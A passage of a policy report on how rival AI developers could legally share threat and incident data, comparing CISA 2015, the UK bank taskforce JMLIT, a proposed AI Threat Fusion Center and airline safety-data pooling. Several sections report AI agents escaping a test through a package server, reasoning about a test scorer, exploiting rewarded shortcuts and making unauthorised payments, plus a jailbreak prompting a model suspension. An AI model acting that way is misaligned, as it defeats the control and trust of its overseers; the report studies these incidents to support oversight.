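Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the antitrust exemption among the law's protections. The firm considers the Act's override of state and other laws critical because it let companies share without fear of crippling lawsuits. CISA's *Resources for Lawyers* lists most of the other protections. All of the protections come with conditions. A company must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it sends material to the government electronically, it generally has to use DHS's process to be protected from lawsuits. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) says that permission to share can apply even where the protection from lawsuits does not, so a company can share lawfully and still have to defend itself in court.

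The law has produced a great deal of sharing, at least by volume. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that DHS shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, 40 times as many as in 2017. However, most such items are single addresses or file signatures, and the department's inspector general later found that traffic through its automated programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

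### Two items put to the test

The first case is the network address in the hospital example. The customer has no permission to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network, so the activity is an unauthorised effort against an information system, and the address helps to identify it. The developer that notices the activity removes details unrelated to the attack and sends the address to its rival, which searches its own logs. Congress had this situation in mind, and the Act protects both companies.

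The second item is an account of a model's own misconduct. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to send its rivals a full account of what its responders found on June 27, when agents were using the package server to get out of a test, together with what it later learned about the cause. A lawyer would have had to divide the account into parts:

| Part of the account | Protection under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
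| Flaws in the package server | Yes | They are security vulnerabilities |
| How the agents reached the internet | Probably | It is a method of defeating a security control, if the agents' effort was "unauthorised" |
| The agents' reasoning about the test and its scorer | Doubtful | It explains their behaviour but is hardly necessary to identify a threat |
| How training rewarded unintended shortcuts | Probably not | It describes how the company builds its models, and may touch on competitive plans |

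These are readings of the statute's wording, and a court might read it differently. The second row is uncertain because OpenAI itself had started the agents, given them access to the server and told them to hack. The federal agencies invented the term "control incident" for the same reason. A lawyer could argue that the agents exceeded their permission as soon as they left the test. This seems the better view, but a cautious lawyer would not want to rely on it. Some control incidents fall outside the Act more clearly. For example, an agent that makes an unauthorised payment with credentials its operator gave it may never threaten the security of any computer.

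Companies can share unprotected material if they accept the risk, but their lawyers would tend to advise sharing only the first two rows of the account. Rivals would then learn which server to repair and how to close the route to the internet, but not why the agents had looked for one. OpenAI's own repair of the server did not stop its agents from cooperating, which suggests that sharing only those fixes would achieve little.

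The Act also may not cover all the model copying that the companies are trying to stop, because its definition of a threat excludes actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service. It covers a copier who breaks into accounts or steals keys, but one who signs up under a false name and asks a great many questions may have done little more than break the terms. A developer could reply that fraudulent access is an attack on its system. Some proposals would extend the antitrust exemption to AI safety information in general.

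### A law that keeps expiring

The Act is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress passed it for ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, during a dispute over government funding. Since then lawmakers have renewed it only for months at a time, usually by attaching it to a spending bill. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) records one extension to January 30, 2026, and a second to September 30 after another lapse of a few days. Neither extension changed the definitions. A third, signed in September, set the current expiration date.

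Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, as the main obstacle to a long renewal that otherwise has bipartisan support. He wants the law to address his concerns about free speech. Industry groups wrote to House leaders in July that, according to the administration, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

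The annual defence bill is the best prospect for a long renewal. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version would keep the Act in force through 2035 and that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep this provision. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, names banks and utilities among the industries behind the request. The House text would also define AI and cover its use for cybersecurity. As MeriTalk describes it, though, the text would not make an account of a model's misconduct a protected indicator.

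The bill's future is doubtful. A Senate vote to begin debating its version failed in July, 50 to 46, and the November elections then gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said in mid-November that the bill faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future". Another short extension is plausible.

If the Act lapsed, sharing would remain legal and material that companies had already shared would stay protected, but new exchanges would be exposed to ordinary antitrust and liability law. The February 2026 renewal retroactively covered the earlier gap, but a lawyer advising a company during that gap could not have known it would. This uncertainty is more serious for a new center than for an established ISAC whose members have traded indicators for years, because companies would be deciding whether to join and writing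 the center's rules while the Act's protections might lapse within weeks.

### The end of CIPAC and its replacement

Companies also need somewhere to discuss threats with officials in more general terms. From 2006, representatives of each critical industry met government agencies through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings. Successive secretaries of homeland security exempted CIPAC from that law so its members could discuss weaknesses in private, according to a 2024 notice of its charter available from the eRulemaking Program. The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025 under an executive order issued the previous month, as CISA's *CIPAC Frequently Asked Questions* confirms.

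CIPAC's successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived nearly 16 months later. The official notice of July 1, 2026, summarised in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), set up ANCHOR-CI with sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the secretary through CISA's director. Its initial term is two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). Its meetings are closed, as CIPAC's were, but CISA must post the agendas, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals.

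Industry bodies complain that the notice omits legal protection for participants. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* argues that CIPAC protected participants from liability, so executives could discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and that ANCHOR-CI does not. The loss may be smaller than this suggests. The exemption described in the 2024 notice concerned open meetings, not immunity from lawsuits, and ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption. Indicators that qualify under the 2015 Act also remain protected while the Act is in force. Still, executives who believe they have lost protection will say less, whether or not they are right. A developer's near miss that does not qualify as an indicator has no evident protection in an ANCHOR-CI meeting.

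Industry councils picked their own representatives under CIPAC, but CISA now approves proposed members and can appoint others, according to the HIPAA Journal. This could help AI developers, which had no critical sector of their own in the old system. Andersen said in February that the new framework would make room for organisations without a clear place in the old one, and for working groups on particular topics. Frontier developers also have reason to notice the government's say over membership, since the administration had temporarily imposed an export-control ban on Anthropic.

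## Joint analysis units: the bank taskforce and the proposed AI Threat Fusion Center

Competing banks in Britain have examined criminal cases with the police since 2015 through the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT). In July 2026 Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency who now works at GovAI, proposed a comparable unit for AI, the AI Threat Fusion Center, where frontier developers and intelligence agencies would study dangerous misuse together. There is no public sign that the US government has set it up, so the British taskforce offers better evidence of what such a unit can achieve. However, the banks use the taskforce to investigate their customers, not their own failures, which limits the comparison.

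### The law that lets banks share

Money launderers often spread funds over several banks, so each bank sees only part of the scheme, much like the two developers in the hospital example. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, but *The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime* (Maxwell and Artingstall, 2017) found that 80 to 90% of these reports were of no use to active investigations. *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, attributes this to banks receiving little guidance on what the police are looking for and the authorities lacking the staff to assess so many reports. Most countries also forbid banks from telling one another about particular suspects.

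Britain gets round this with section 7 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*. Anyone may give information to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which fights organised crime, if this serves one of its functions. The NCA may then pass information to others, including a bank, for purposes such as preventing or detecting crime. Disclosures that follow these rules do not breach any duty of confidence, including a bank's duty to keep its customers' records private. Schedule 7 of the Act restricts what recipients may pass on and makes wrongful disclosure an offence.

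This British gateway depends mainly on the purpose of a disclosure, whereas the American Act of 2015 protects particular kinds of technical information. A British bank's lawyer therefore does not have to decide whether each line of a document counts as an indicator. A similar gateway for AI could cover an agent's reasoning as easily as a network address. But the British law also lets the NCA use information obtained for one function in any of its others, which might alarm a company with something to hide.

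### How a case moves through the taskforce

The core of JMLIT is its Operations Group. *Multi Agency Collaboration*, a slide presentation on how the taskforce worked after its pilot ended in April 2016, lists the group's members as 13 banks, the NCA, the City of London Police, the tax authority and two anti-fraud bodies. Their vetted representatives met weekly at the NCA's headquarters under a formal information-sharing agreement.

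Suppose detectives suspect a haulage company of laundering money for people smugglers, but know of only one account. An investigator gives the group the names of the company and its director, and the banks search their records. One bank finds a second company owned by the director, another finds regular cash deposits into that company's account, and a third finds payments from it to a property abroad. Each finding might have an innocent explanation, but together the group can see that the cash passes through both companies and leaves the country.

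The detectives now know which records to demand from which banks, and can apply for court orders to obtain them as formal evidence. They may also ask a bank to keep an account open for a while, because closing it would warn the suspect. When the banks file suspicious activity reports linked to the taskforce, they add a special code so that the NCA can find the reports. If the scheme is new, the taskforce can describe it, without the sensitive details, in an alert to banks that were not at the meeting. Separate expert groups study the methods used in particular kinds of crime.

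U4 describes a case from 2022, when the Ministry of Defence's police were investigating a company over suspected fraud in a defence contract. The Operations Group identified 45 accounts that the police had not known about, and the authorities eventually froze £53 million. In 2023 the group helped investigate the criminals behind Reveton, an early service that rented out ransomware. According to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025), this work identified 11 new subjects and another bank account.

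### From weekly meetings to a standing team

The Operations Group usually needs a suspect before it can start, but Data Fusion, which the NCA and several banks began to test in July 2024, can find suspects in the data. Banks supply selected account and transaction records, and a Joint Analytical Team of police officers, bank investigators and data scientists searches the combined records. The team became permanent in July 2025 and sits inside the NCA. Of all JMLIT's activities, it comes closest to a joint analysis unit as defined at the start, because its members work on the same evidence every day instead of answering one another's questions once a week.

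During the pilot, the team produced more than 300 pieces of intelligence for the police. One concerned a group from the Western Balkans that the police suspected of moving criminal cash across borders. The team's work helped the police identify the suspects, four of whom they arrested, and gave the police grounds to propose a separate charge of mortgage fraud. The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* adds that since July 2025 the team has sent over 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and over 50 to banks, which can use them to adjust their own controls.

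JMLIT now has more than 200 member organisations, but only eight banks take part in Data Fusion, and five of them lend it staff. The most sensitive data stays within this small group, while a much larger group receives alerts. A two-tier AI-ISAC would work in much the same way.

The Netherlands has a similar team, the Fintell Alliance, in which employees of four large banks work alongside the national financial intelligence unit. U4 cites a case from an international review in which the team uncovered an underground banking network with more than 200 accounts, 600 companies and about €200 million in suspicious transactions. The reviewers thought it unlikely that any one bank could have identified the scheme. This is better evidence for joint analysis than a count of arrests, because the finding depended on combining the records.

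### What the results prove

For the year to March 2026, the National Crime Agency (NCA) credits JMLIT with 1,638 newly identified accounts, 326 new suspects, 105 arrests and £47.2 million identified, frozen, seized or subject to recovery proceedings. The agency's *National Economic Crime Centre* page gives totals of more than 10,700 accounts, 391 arrests and £248 million from 2015 to the end of 2024. The 105 arrests in the latest year are well over twice the 2015–2024 average of about 40 a year.

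These figures include results that JMLIT produced only indirectly, and the NCA does not estimate how many of the arrests the police would have made anyway. But the NCA's anniversary announcement attributes 419 arrests "directly" to the partnership's intelligence. U4 found no comprehensive independent evaluation of any such partnership. The sums are also small compared with the amount of money laundered. The NCA says the Russian-speaking networks it is pursuing in a single operation launder tens of billions of dollars a year.

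*Expanding the Capability of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that these partnerships have limited capacity for cases. If the taskforce has to turn cases away, the NCA could run a fairer test by comparing them with similar cases the taskforce accepted, to see whether the police found more accounts or finished sooner with the banks' help. An AI unit could make the same comparison from its first month, which would be much easier than reconstructing its effect after ten years.

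### Criticisms of the taskforce

Small firms have complained that they cannot join these partnerships. In an interview cited by U4, a representative of financial technology companies said that many were "considered too small". Criminals can exploit this by moving to a firm that receives less of the shared information. Because large banks dominate many of the partnerships, they may also steer public priorities towards the crimes that cost them most.

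Customers face a different risk, which is losing an account over a shared suspicion they do not know about and so can hardly dispute. By the end of 2024 JMLIT's work had led to the closure of more than 8,100 accounts, or about 20 for every arrest. The ratio does not show how many of the customers were innocent, since one criminal may have many accounts and some criminals live abroad. But closing an account requires much less evidence than convicting its owner. Legal scholars whom U4 cites also doubt that informal exchanges of personal data comply with European privacy law. RUSI's *Public–Private Partnerships and Financial Crime* warns that critics may come to see such partnerships as a form of "mass surveillance", and recommends including dissenting voices in the discussion from the start.

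Some critics question whether the authorities need the partnerships. The police can already obtain records with a warrant, and Vogel, one of the scholars in U4's review, suggests that the real problem is often a shortage of public staff to read the reports that banks already send. More staff would help, but they would not tell the banks what to look for, and the Dutch case suggests that bank employees recognise things that an official reading separate reports might miss.

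The criticism most relevant to AI is that a bank in a voluntary exchange chooses what to disclose, so it can leave out records that show it failed to check a customer properly. Regulators may also hesitate to punish a bank that is helping the police, and U4 quotes a law firm that listed a lower risk of enforcement as a major reason to take part. JMLIT therefore shows that rivals will pool evidence about criminals, but it offers no comparable evidence that they will disclose their own failures.

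### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The American proposal grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release and gave access to selected cyber defenders through Project Glasswing. On June 12, the government forced the company to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. The company restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government.

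Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides improvised the rules because they had no shared facts. In a standing unit, specialists from both sides could have run the jailbreak together to establish which requests it unlocked, how reliably it worked and whether the answers would have helped an attacker who already had other tools. That might have taken days instead of weeks. The two sides could still have disagreed about how much risk justified a suspension, but they would have been working from the same test results.

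### What the AI Threat Fusion Center would do

The center would give the government and frontier developers a permanent, two-way classified channel. Intelligence agencies would share what they know about hostile states and groups that want to use AI for weapons. Developers need this to design realistic tests and decide what their safety filters should look for. In return, developers would share patterns of suspicious activity, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign actors are misusing or targeting those models. Hersman would exclude proprietary information and logs that identify users.

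For example, suppose an agency learns that a weapons programme buys equipment through a front company. Two developers each have a customer who asks about handling a dangerous virus, and both customers describe the same unusual laboratory set-up. To the developers, this could be vaccine research, and the agency knows only about the purchase. A team with access to all three pieces of information could notice that the set-up matches the equipment and tell the developers what else to search for.

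The center's staff would write risk assessments that combine technical findings with secret intelligence, run classified tests of frontier models, and give companies a regular route for reporting malicious behaviour. They would also advise on whether certain scientific data is too dangerous to publish, and pass on warnings during a crisis.

Hersman wants the center to prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, starting with biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have unclassified ways to exchange warnings about them. Attempts to build biological weapons are rare, the intelligence about them is highly classified, and there is no established channel for sharing it with developers. Hersman cites a benchmark on which AI models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists by 2025, but acknowledges that it measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.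 Starting with biology makes sense because the government and developers each know little of what the other knows. It would also make the center's success hard to judge, since years could pass without a confirmed plot.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave agencies 120 days to arrange partnerships with industry on threat intelligence, joint testing, vetting and data-center security. Hersman proposed adding the center to that work. The deadline fell around October 3, the day before the president announced his Super Intelligence Force.

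### Secrets, anonymous data and the bar on punishment

Companies could not bring their whole safety teams into the center, because security clearances take a long time and Hersman assumes that only US citizens would receive them. Each company would instead have a few cleared experts, and officials could give others one-time briefings on particular secrets. Government and industry would share the costs, and staff could move between them on temporary postings. Australia's version of JMLIT already works partly this way, according to U4. Bank analysts there obtain clearance to read classified intelligence and face restrictions on what they may tell their employers.

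Most engineers would see only the part of a report below the "tear line", where the secret part ends and a version for readers with lower clearance begins. The secret part might name a foreign laboratory and reveal how an agency intercepted its messages, while the version below the line might warn developers about customers who pose as vaccine companies and ask for certain combinations of help. An engineer could build a filter from that warning without learning who the customers were or how the agency identified them.

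The center would also combine anonymised data from several companies internally, so that no company received a rival's records directly. Hersman intends this mainly to reduce antitrust risk. The records would have to be matched before the names were removed. Otherwise, analysts could not tell whether the virus example involved one customer or two.

To reassure companies, Hersman proposes a firewall that would stop the government from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Companies that act in good faith would also get safe harbor protection. The center would collect no foreign intelligence itself and would stay separate from the police. Officials and companies would govern it jointly.

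The proposal does not specify whether the firewall protects only companies or also their customers. A strict reading would prevent the police from using a developer's report to arrest someone preparing a biological attack, which can hardly be the intention. JMLIT avoids this problem because arresting suspects is part of its purpose. A workable rule for the center would let officials use a report to act against a dangerous customer but not to penalise the developer that sent it.

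### A federal hub as the alternative

Before Hersman's article appeared, *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had proposed a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would contribute companies' risk reports and the results of outside tests. The ODNI would combine these with classified intelligence and send warnings to federal agencies and industry.

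| | UK bank taskforce | AI Threat Fusion Center | Federal fusion point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | National Crime Agency | Not yet decided | ODNI, working with CAISI |
| Analysts | Police and bank staff | Cleared staff from government and companies | Government staff |
| Material from companies | Customer and transaction records | Patterns of misuse, risky prompts and outputs, capability findings | Risk reports and test results |
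| What companies receive | Details of suspects, and alerts | Classified intelligence for a few, cleared-down versions for others | Threat intelligence at a suitable classification |
| Limit on government use | Any function of the agency | No punitive regulation or law enforcement | None proposed |

The government could set up the IAPS hub more quickly, because it would mostly connect existing agencies. But developers would only supply and receive intelligence, not help analyse it. An ODNI analyst might read two companies' reports and miss a connection that an engineer would recognise. The hub also depends on CAISI, and Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put its current budget at $15 million.

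IAPS welcomed a later White House executive order for adopting several of the memo's recommendations, but noted that it left important questions about implementation unresolved. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggests another option in *Beyond Corporate Promises*: using an existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, as a point of contact between its members and national security agencies. Companies would then not each need to maintain their own contacts, but a contact point alone does not provide secure computers or analysts with security clearances.

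### The record of earlier fusion centers

Hersman models the proposed center on the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC). Congress established the NCTC in law in 2004, after the inquiry into the September 11, 2001 attacks found that agencies had failed to combine what they knew. The NCTC brings together analysts from different agencies and gives them access to one another's intelligence. Hersman values its secure systems and legal rules for handling information about Americans.

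The NCTC's history also shows that access to the evidence is not enough. On December 25, 2009, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned American officials about him weeks earlier, and agencies held other intelligence that pointed to the plot. Official reviews found that analysts, including those at the NCTC, had not connected this information. An AI center would face the same difficulty if it collected thousands of worrying prompts without assigning a specific person to follow up on each one. The NCTC is a weaker guide to relations between companies, since the agencies that supply its intelligence do not compete for customers.

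State and local fusion centers, which share information between police forces and federal agencies, have a worse record. In 2012, investigators for a US Senate subcommittee concluded that much of what the centers had reported to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) over a 13-month period was of little use. DHS had withheld nearly a third of the draft reports, often because they contained nothing useful or might have breached rules on civil liberties. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot.

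The subcommittee's parent committee defended the centers. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, replied that this defence ignored several key findings, and that the centers operated largely out of public view and without meaningful federal oversight. It also complained that DHS could not say clearly how much support it gave any one center.

The comparison with Hersman's proposal is imperfect, because she wants a single center with a narrow subject and technical staff, but it does suggest how such a center could fail. Staff with few real plots to report may report ordinary behaviour instead, and honest biology researchers ask many questions that sound alarming. The center would therefore need a better measure of success than the number of reports it sends, such as how often a report led a developer to change a safeguard or an agency to change its assessment of a threat.

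### Links with other governments

Hersman would start by linking national bodies, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and might later add the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada and New Zealand). She rejects a fully international center because it would take too long to negotiate.

The United States and China took a much smaller step in September 2026, agreeing on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. There is no public evidence that either has used it. In Delo that autumn, Lee and Hedlin wrote of its use as still to come, and argued that neither government could count on getting the necessary information from its own companies. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the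 best technical experts there work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

### Objections to the center

The citizenship rule could keep out the people who most need the center's findings. Frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, and the engineer who understands a particular safeguard may be one of them. Under a tear line, a cleared colleague can tell that engineer what to change but not why. If the change would block thousands of legitimate researchers, the engineer cannot judge whether the threat justifies it. Hersman accepts that secrets cannot circulate widely inside the companies and relies on quick declassification to reduce the problem. That would work only if intelligence agencies declassified material much faster than they normally like to.

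Trust became harder to establish after June, when the government suspended two models over a jailbreak. Hersman describes the government's conduct as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and argues that this makes a permanent channel more necessary. A developer's lawyers could conclude the opposite, because the center would ask companies to provide jailbreaks and capability findings. A ban on using these submissions to punish companies would not fully address the lawyers' concern, because officials who learn that a model is dangerous may still suspend it for safety reasons, and the company would lose the same revenue. The rules would have to state who can order a suspension, on what evidence, and how quickly the company can appeal. Otherwise, companies might send only material that makes their safeguards look good.

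The proposal should also address the effect on users more fully. People tell AI models about their health, work and politics, and the text of a prompt can identify its writer even without a name attached. Excluding identifiable logs and borrowing the NCTC's rules for data about Americans would help, but many users are not American. The banks' experience suggests that people can lose access to a service on suspicion alone. An outside body with clearance to inspect the center's files could check whether the center was collecting more than it needed, and users who lost an account could ask that body to review the decision.

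The center would help least with control incidents, because its design assumes that a hostile person or state is behind the danger. It would not collect records of what a developer's own agents did without instructions. Hersman published the proposal on July 15, 2026, one day before Hugging Face disclosed an attack that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents, so she could not have taken that case into account. *After Mythos* goes slightly further. It recommends testing developers' internal models and extending CAISI's tests to loss of control, though such tests would not replace a shared investigation after an incident.

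A classified center would in any case be poorly suited to such investigations. The evidence about OpenAI's agents came from a company's own logs and transcripts, not from spies, and engineers at every developer could use it, whatever their nationality. Moving it into a classified setting would make it harder to share. The engineers need a place where a company can describe its own mistake in detail to its competitors, and neither the bank taskforce nor the intelligence agencies have much experience running one.

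## How rival airlines pool safety data

American airlines run the most developed system in which competitors pool evidence about their own mistakes. Pilots and other staff have reported their errors to NASA since the 1970s, and since 2007 airlines have also contributed recordings of routine flights to a shared analysis programme. The system relies heavily on removing names from the data. US nuclear plants, which are fewer, instead let their peers inspect them without anonymity but keep the results from the public.

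### Reports that go to NASA

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends below the assigned altitude, but lands safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wants to learn about such errors, but it can also suspend the pilot's licence, which gives the pilot a reason to keep quiet. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and soon arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

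The pilot's form has a strip with a name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask the pilot questions. They then time-stamp the strip and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify a person. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA will not release identifying information to the FAA, and the FAA will not ask for it. The FAA also says that NASA has never breached this confidentiality. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

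The receipt is useful if the FAA learns about the error another way, such as from radar. The agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within 10 days and has had no violation in the past five years. The error must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

This protects individuals, not airlines. A similar channel for AI might have let the OpenAI staff who saw agents leaving their test on June 27 report it to an outside body themselves. But AI engineers have no federal license that could be suspended, so they would mainly need protection from their employer.

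### The warnings before Lexington

On August 27, 2006, a Comair flight in Lexington, Kentucky, tried to take off from the wrong runway and ran off the end, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. Rosenkrans's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* describes how analysts then searched 5.4 million records in ten days to see how often crews had made the same mistake.

*Wrong Runway Departures* (2007), from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry that recommends safety measures, describes a search that found 696 relevant reports from 1981 to 2006. Of these, 117 involved airlines, and 71% of the airline reports came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). After a panel of experts removed duplicates, irrelevant cases and reports with too little detail, 80 events remained. About half had happened at four airports, with 24%, or about 19, at Cleveland.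 These airports had features in common, such as a taxiway leading to several runway entrances close together.

Eighty events in 26 years is about three a year for the whole country. If they had been spread evenly across 20 airlines, each would have had four, probably at different airports. Jay Pardee, who led the FAA's analysis office, thought no single airline's database would have contained more than one. He put the number of earlier events at 116, which seems to be the count before the panel excluded some. After the study, the FAA asked airlines to train crews to avoid the most persistent causes, and analysts checked other airports used by airlines for the same features.

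The warnings had been available for years, but nobody had searched for the pattern. CAST also could not tell from the reports whether the problem was getting worse, because fewer reports could mean fewer errors or less reporting. To calculate rates, analysts needed data from flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

### How the shared analysis works

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) began in October 2007. Airlines contribute two kinds of private data. One is a recording of each flight's speed, height, engine power and other measurements, which many airlines already reviewed themselves. The other is reports that pilots and other employees send to their own airline under an agreement that favours correcting mistakes over punishing them. A recording can show that an aircraft came in too fast, and a report may explain that the controller had asked the crew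 to hurry.

MITRE, the non-profit that also runs the AI incident initiative described earlier, holds and analyses the pooled data. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE that sets out how to remove identifying details and what analysts may do with the rest. In the original design, source data stayed on the airline's computers, and software sent only de-identified data to MITRE over a one-way encrypted connection. ASIAS's *About* page says that contributors still own their data and that no other participant can access it directly.

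An executive board of government and industry representatives, including airlines, chooses the studies and decides where the results go. Airline specialists join the teams that carry out the studies. Participants may use the information only to improve safety, not to punish anyone. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an agreement on federal accident investigators' access to the data also forbids the parties from measuring the safety of any individual contributor.

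Federal law supports these promises. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using recordings collected under an approved programme to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A statute, 49 U.S.C. § 44735, limits the FAA's public release of voluntarily submitted safety data. A study of low-altitude alerts (ASIAS, 2024) carries a warning, citing this statute, that its material may be protected.

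The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) had data from seven airlines in April 2008 and 40 in November 2011. *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reported that analysts could by then search 83,000 staff reports and recordings of 7.7 million flights. *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* (Mark) later put the number of airlines at 47. Members see results early and can compare themselves with other members. Non-members eventually get most of the findings and may attend the FAA's twice-yearly meetings, where airlines describe problems to one another. An airline could therefore benefit without contributing, but most large airlines joined.

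### The false alarms near Oakland

Airliners carry a system that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground. By 2007 pilots were reporting many of these warnings on approaches to airports near mountains, often when the aircraft was in no immediate danger. Crews who get frequent false alarms can learn to ignore real ones. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) quotes a safety director at Southwest Airlines as saying that some of the airline's crews had decided there was no hazard and carried on.

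An airline working alone could see where its own aircraft had set off the alarm, and might then have looked for the cause in its pilots' flying or its warning software. In December 2007 ASIAS began a study that added the FAA's radar tracks, maps of the terrain and the minimum vectoring altitudes around each airport. A minimum vectoring altitude is the lowest height to which a controller may direct an aircraft in a given area, and it should keep it at least 1,000 or 2,000 feet above any obstacle.

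The analysts laid the radar tracks over these areas. At one airport, at least six arriving aircraft had dropped below the minimum altitude in one day, and their routes matched the ones that produced the alarms. Controllers had given some flights sharp turns or steep descents, which made it hard to stay above the minimum. The analysts also found that several of the minimum altitudes did not suit the terrain. Don Gunther, then head of safety at Continental Airlines and co-chair of the ASIAS board, told Rosenkrans that individual airlines would not have discovered this from their own analyses. The airlines could not have corrected it either, because the FAA sets these altitudes.

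The analysts first recognised the pattern near Oakland, California, and the FAA looked for it at other airports. In August 2009 CAST asked the FAA to re-examine, within a year, the altitudes at the airports with the worst problems, and to make any necessary changes within two years. CAST estimated that the work would take the equivalent of two full-time employees, one of them to make the changes. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) marks the work as complete. The FAA also tested a more precise approach route at Oakland that kept aircraft clear of the high ground.

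Pardee predicted that these measures, together with better warning software, would eliminate more than 98% of the unnecessary alarms. CAST expected most of the improvement to come from the software, and the new altitudes were mainly for aircraft that could not take the upgrade. CAST's record does not show how many altitudes the FAA changed or how many alarms occurred afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence that pooling data can find a cause that separate airlines would miss, but weaker evidence that pooling made flying safer.

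A study of collision warnings had a similar advantage. Southwest could see when one of its aircraft had received a warning but could not identify the other aircraft involved. Radar data showed whether the other aircraft was a private plane or another airliner.

### Comparing one airline with the rest

An airline can also use ASIAS to judge its own performance. To make this possible, analysts and 22 airlines agreed on what to measure. An approach counts as "unstabilised" if, for example, the aircraft is below 500 feet and descends faster than 1,500 feet per minute for at least three seconds. Each airline calculates its own rate by this definition, and ASIAS gives it the rate for all participants combined.

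Suppose an airline has 30 unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings, down from 40 a few years earlier. Its managers are pleased until they learn the pooled rate is 15. They now know they still need to improve a lot, but they cannot tell whether a particular rival's rate is 5 or 25. Before the comparisons existed, Southwest's managers could see that their results were improving but had to guess whether those results were good.

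These comparisons were harder than the airlines had expected. Airlines fly different aircraft to different airports, and their recorders vary in quality. They may also differ in whether they remove false alarms from their data. Southwest spent longer than planned checking that it was measuring the same events as the other airlines.

Pooled data can also reveal which of several procedures works best. Flaps are wing panels that provide extra lift, and crews have caused crashes by trying to take off without extending them. CAST's *Takeoff Misconfiguration Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2018) compared error rates under airlines' different rules on when to set the flaps. It concluded that airlines could significantly reduce errors by having crews set the flaps before the aircraft starts to taxi. An airline that has always used one procedure cannot learn this from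 its own flights. The published report contains no error rates, so outsiders cannot check how large the difference was. Airlines have since reviewed their procedures, according to *SE227*, the page that tracks the recommendation, but they may not have changed them.

AI developers could compare the escape rates of agents under different safeguards in the same way. They would have to interpret the results cautiously, because six companies provide only six examples, and the companies' models differ as well as their safeguards.

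Good data does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Crews are supposed to abandon an unstabilised approach and try again. The ALG JSAIT, a joint team that studied these decisions, found that crews did so only 3% of the time, and 16% of the time in the most extreme cases. According to HSToday, government auditors found in 2021 that the FAA had no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis. The agency also did not give its inspectors the national trends that could have improved their work.

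### Why removing names protects AI developers less

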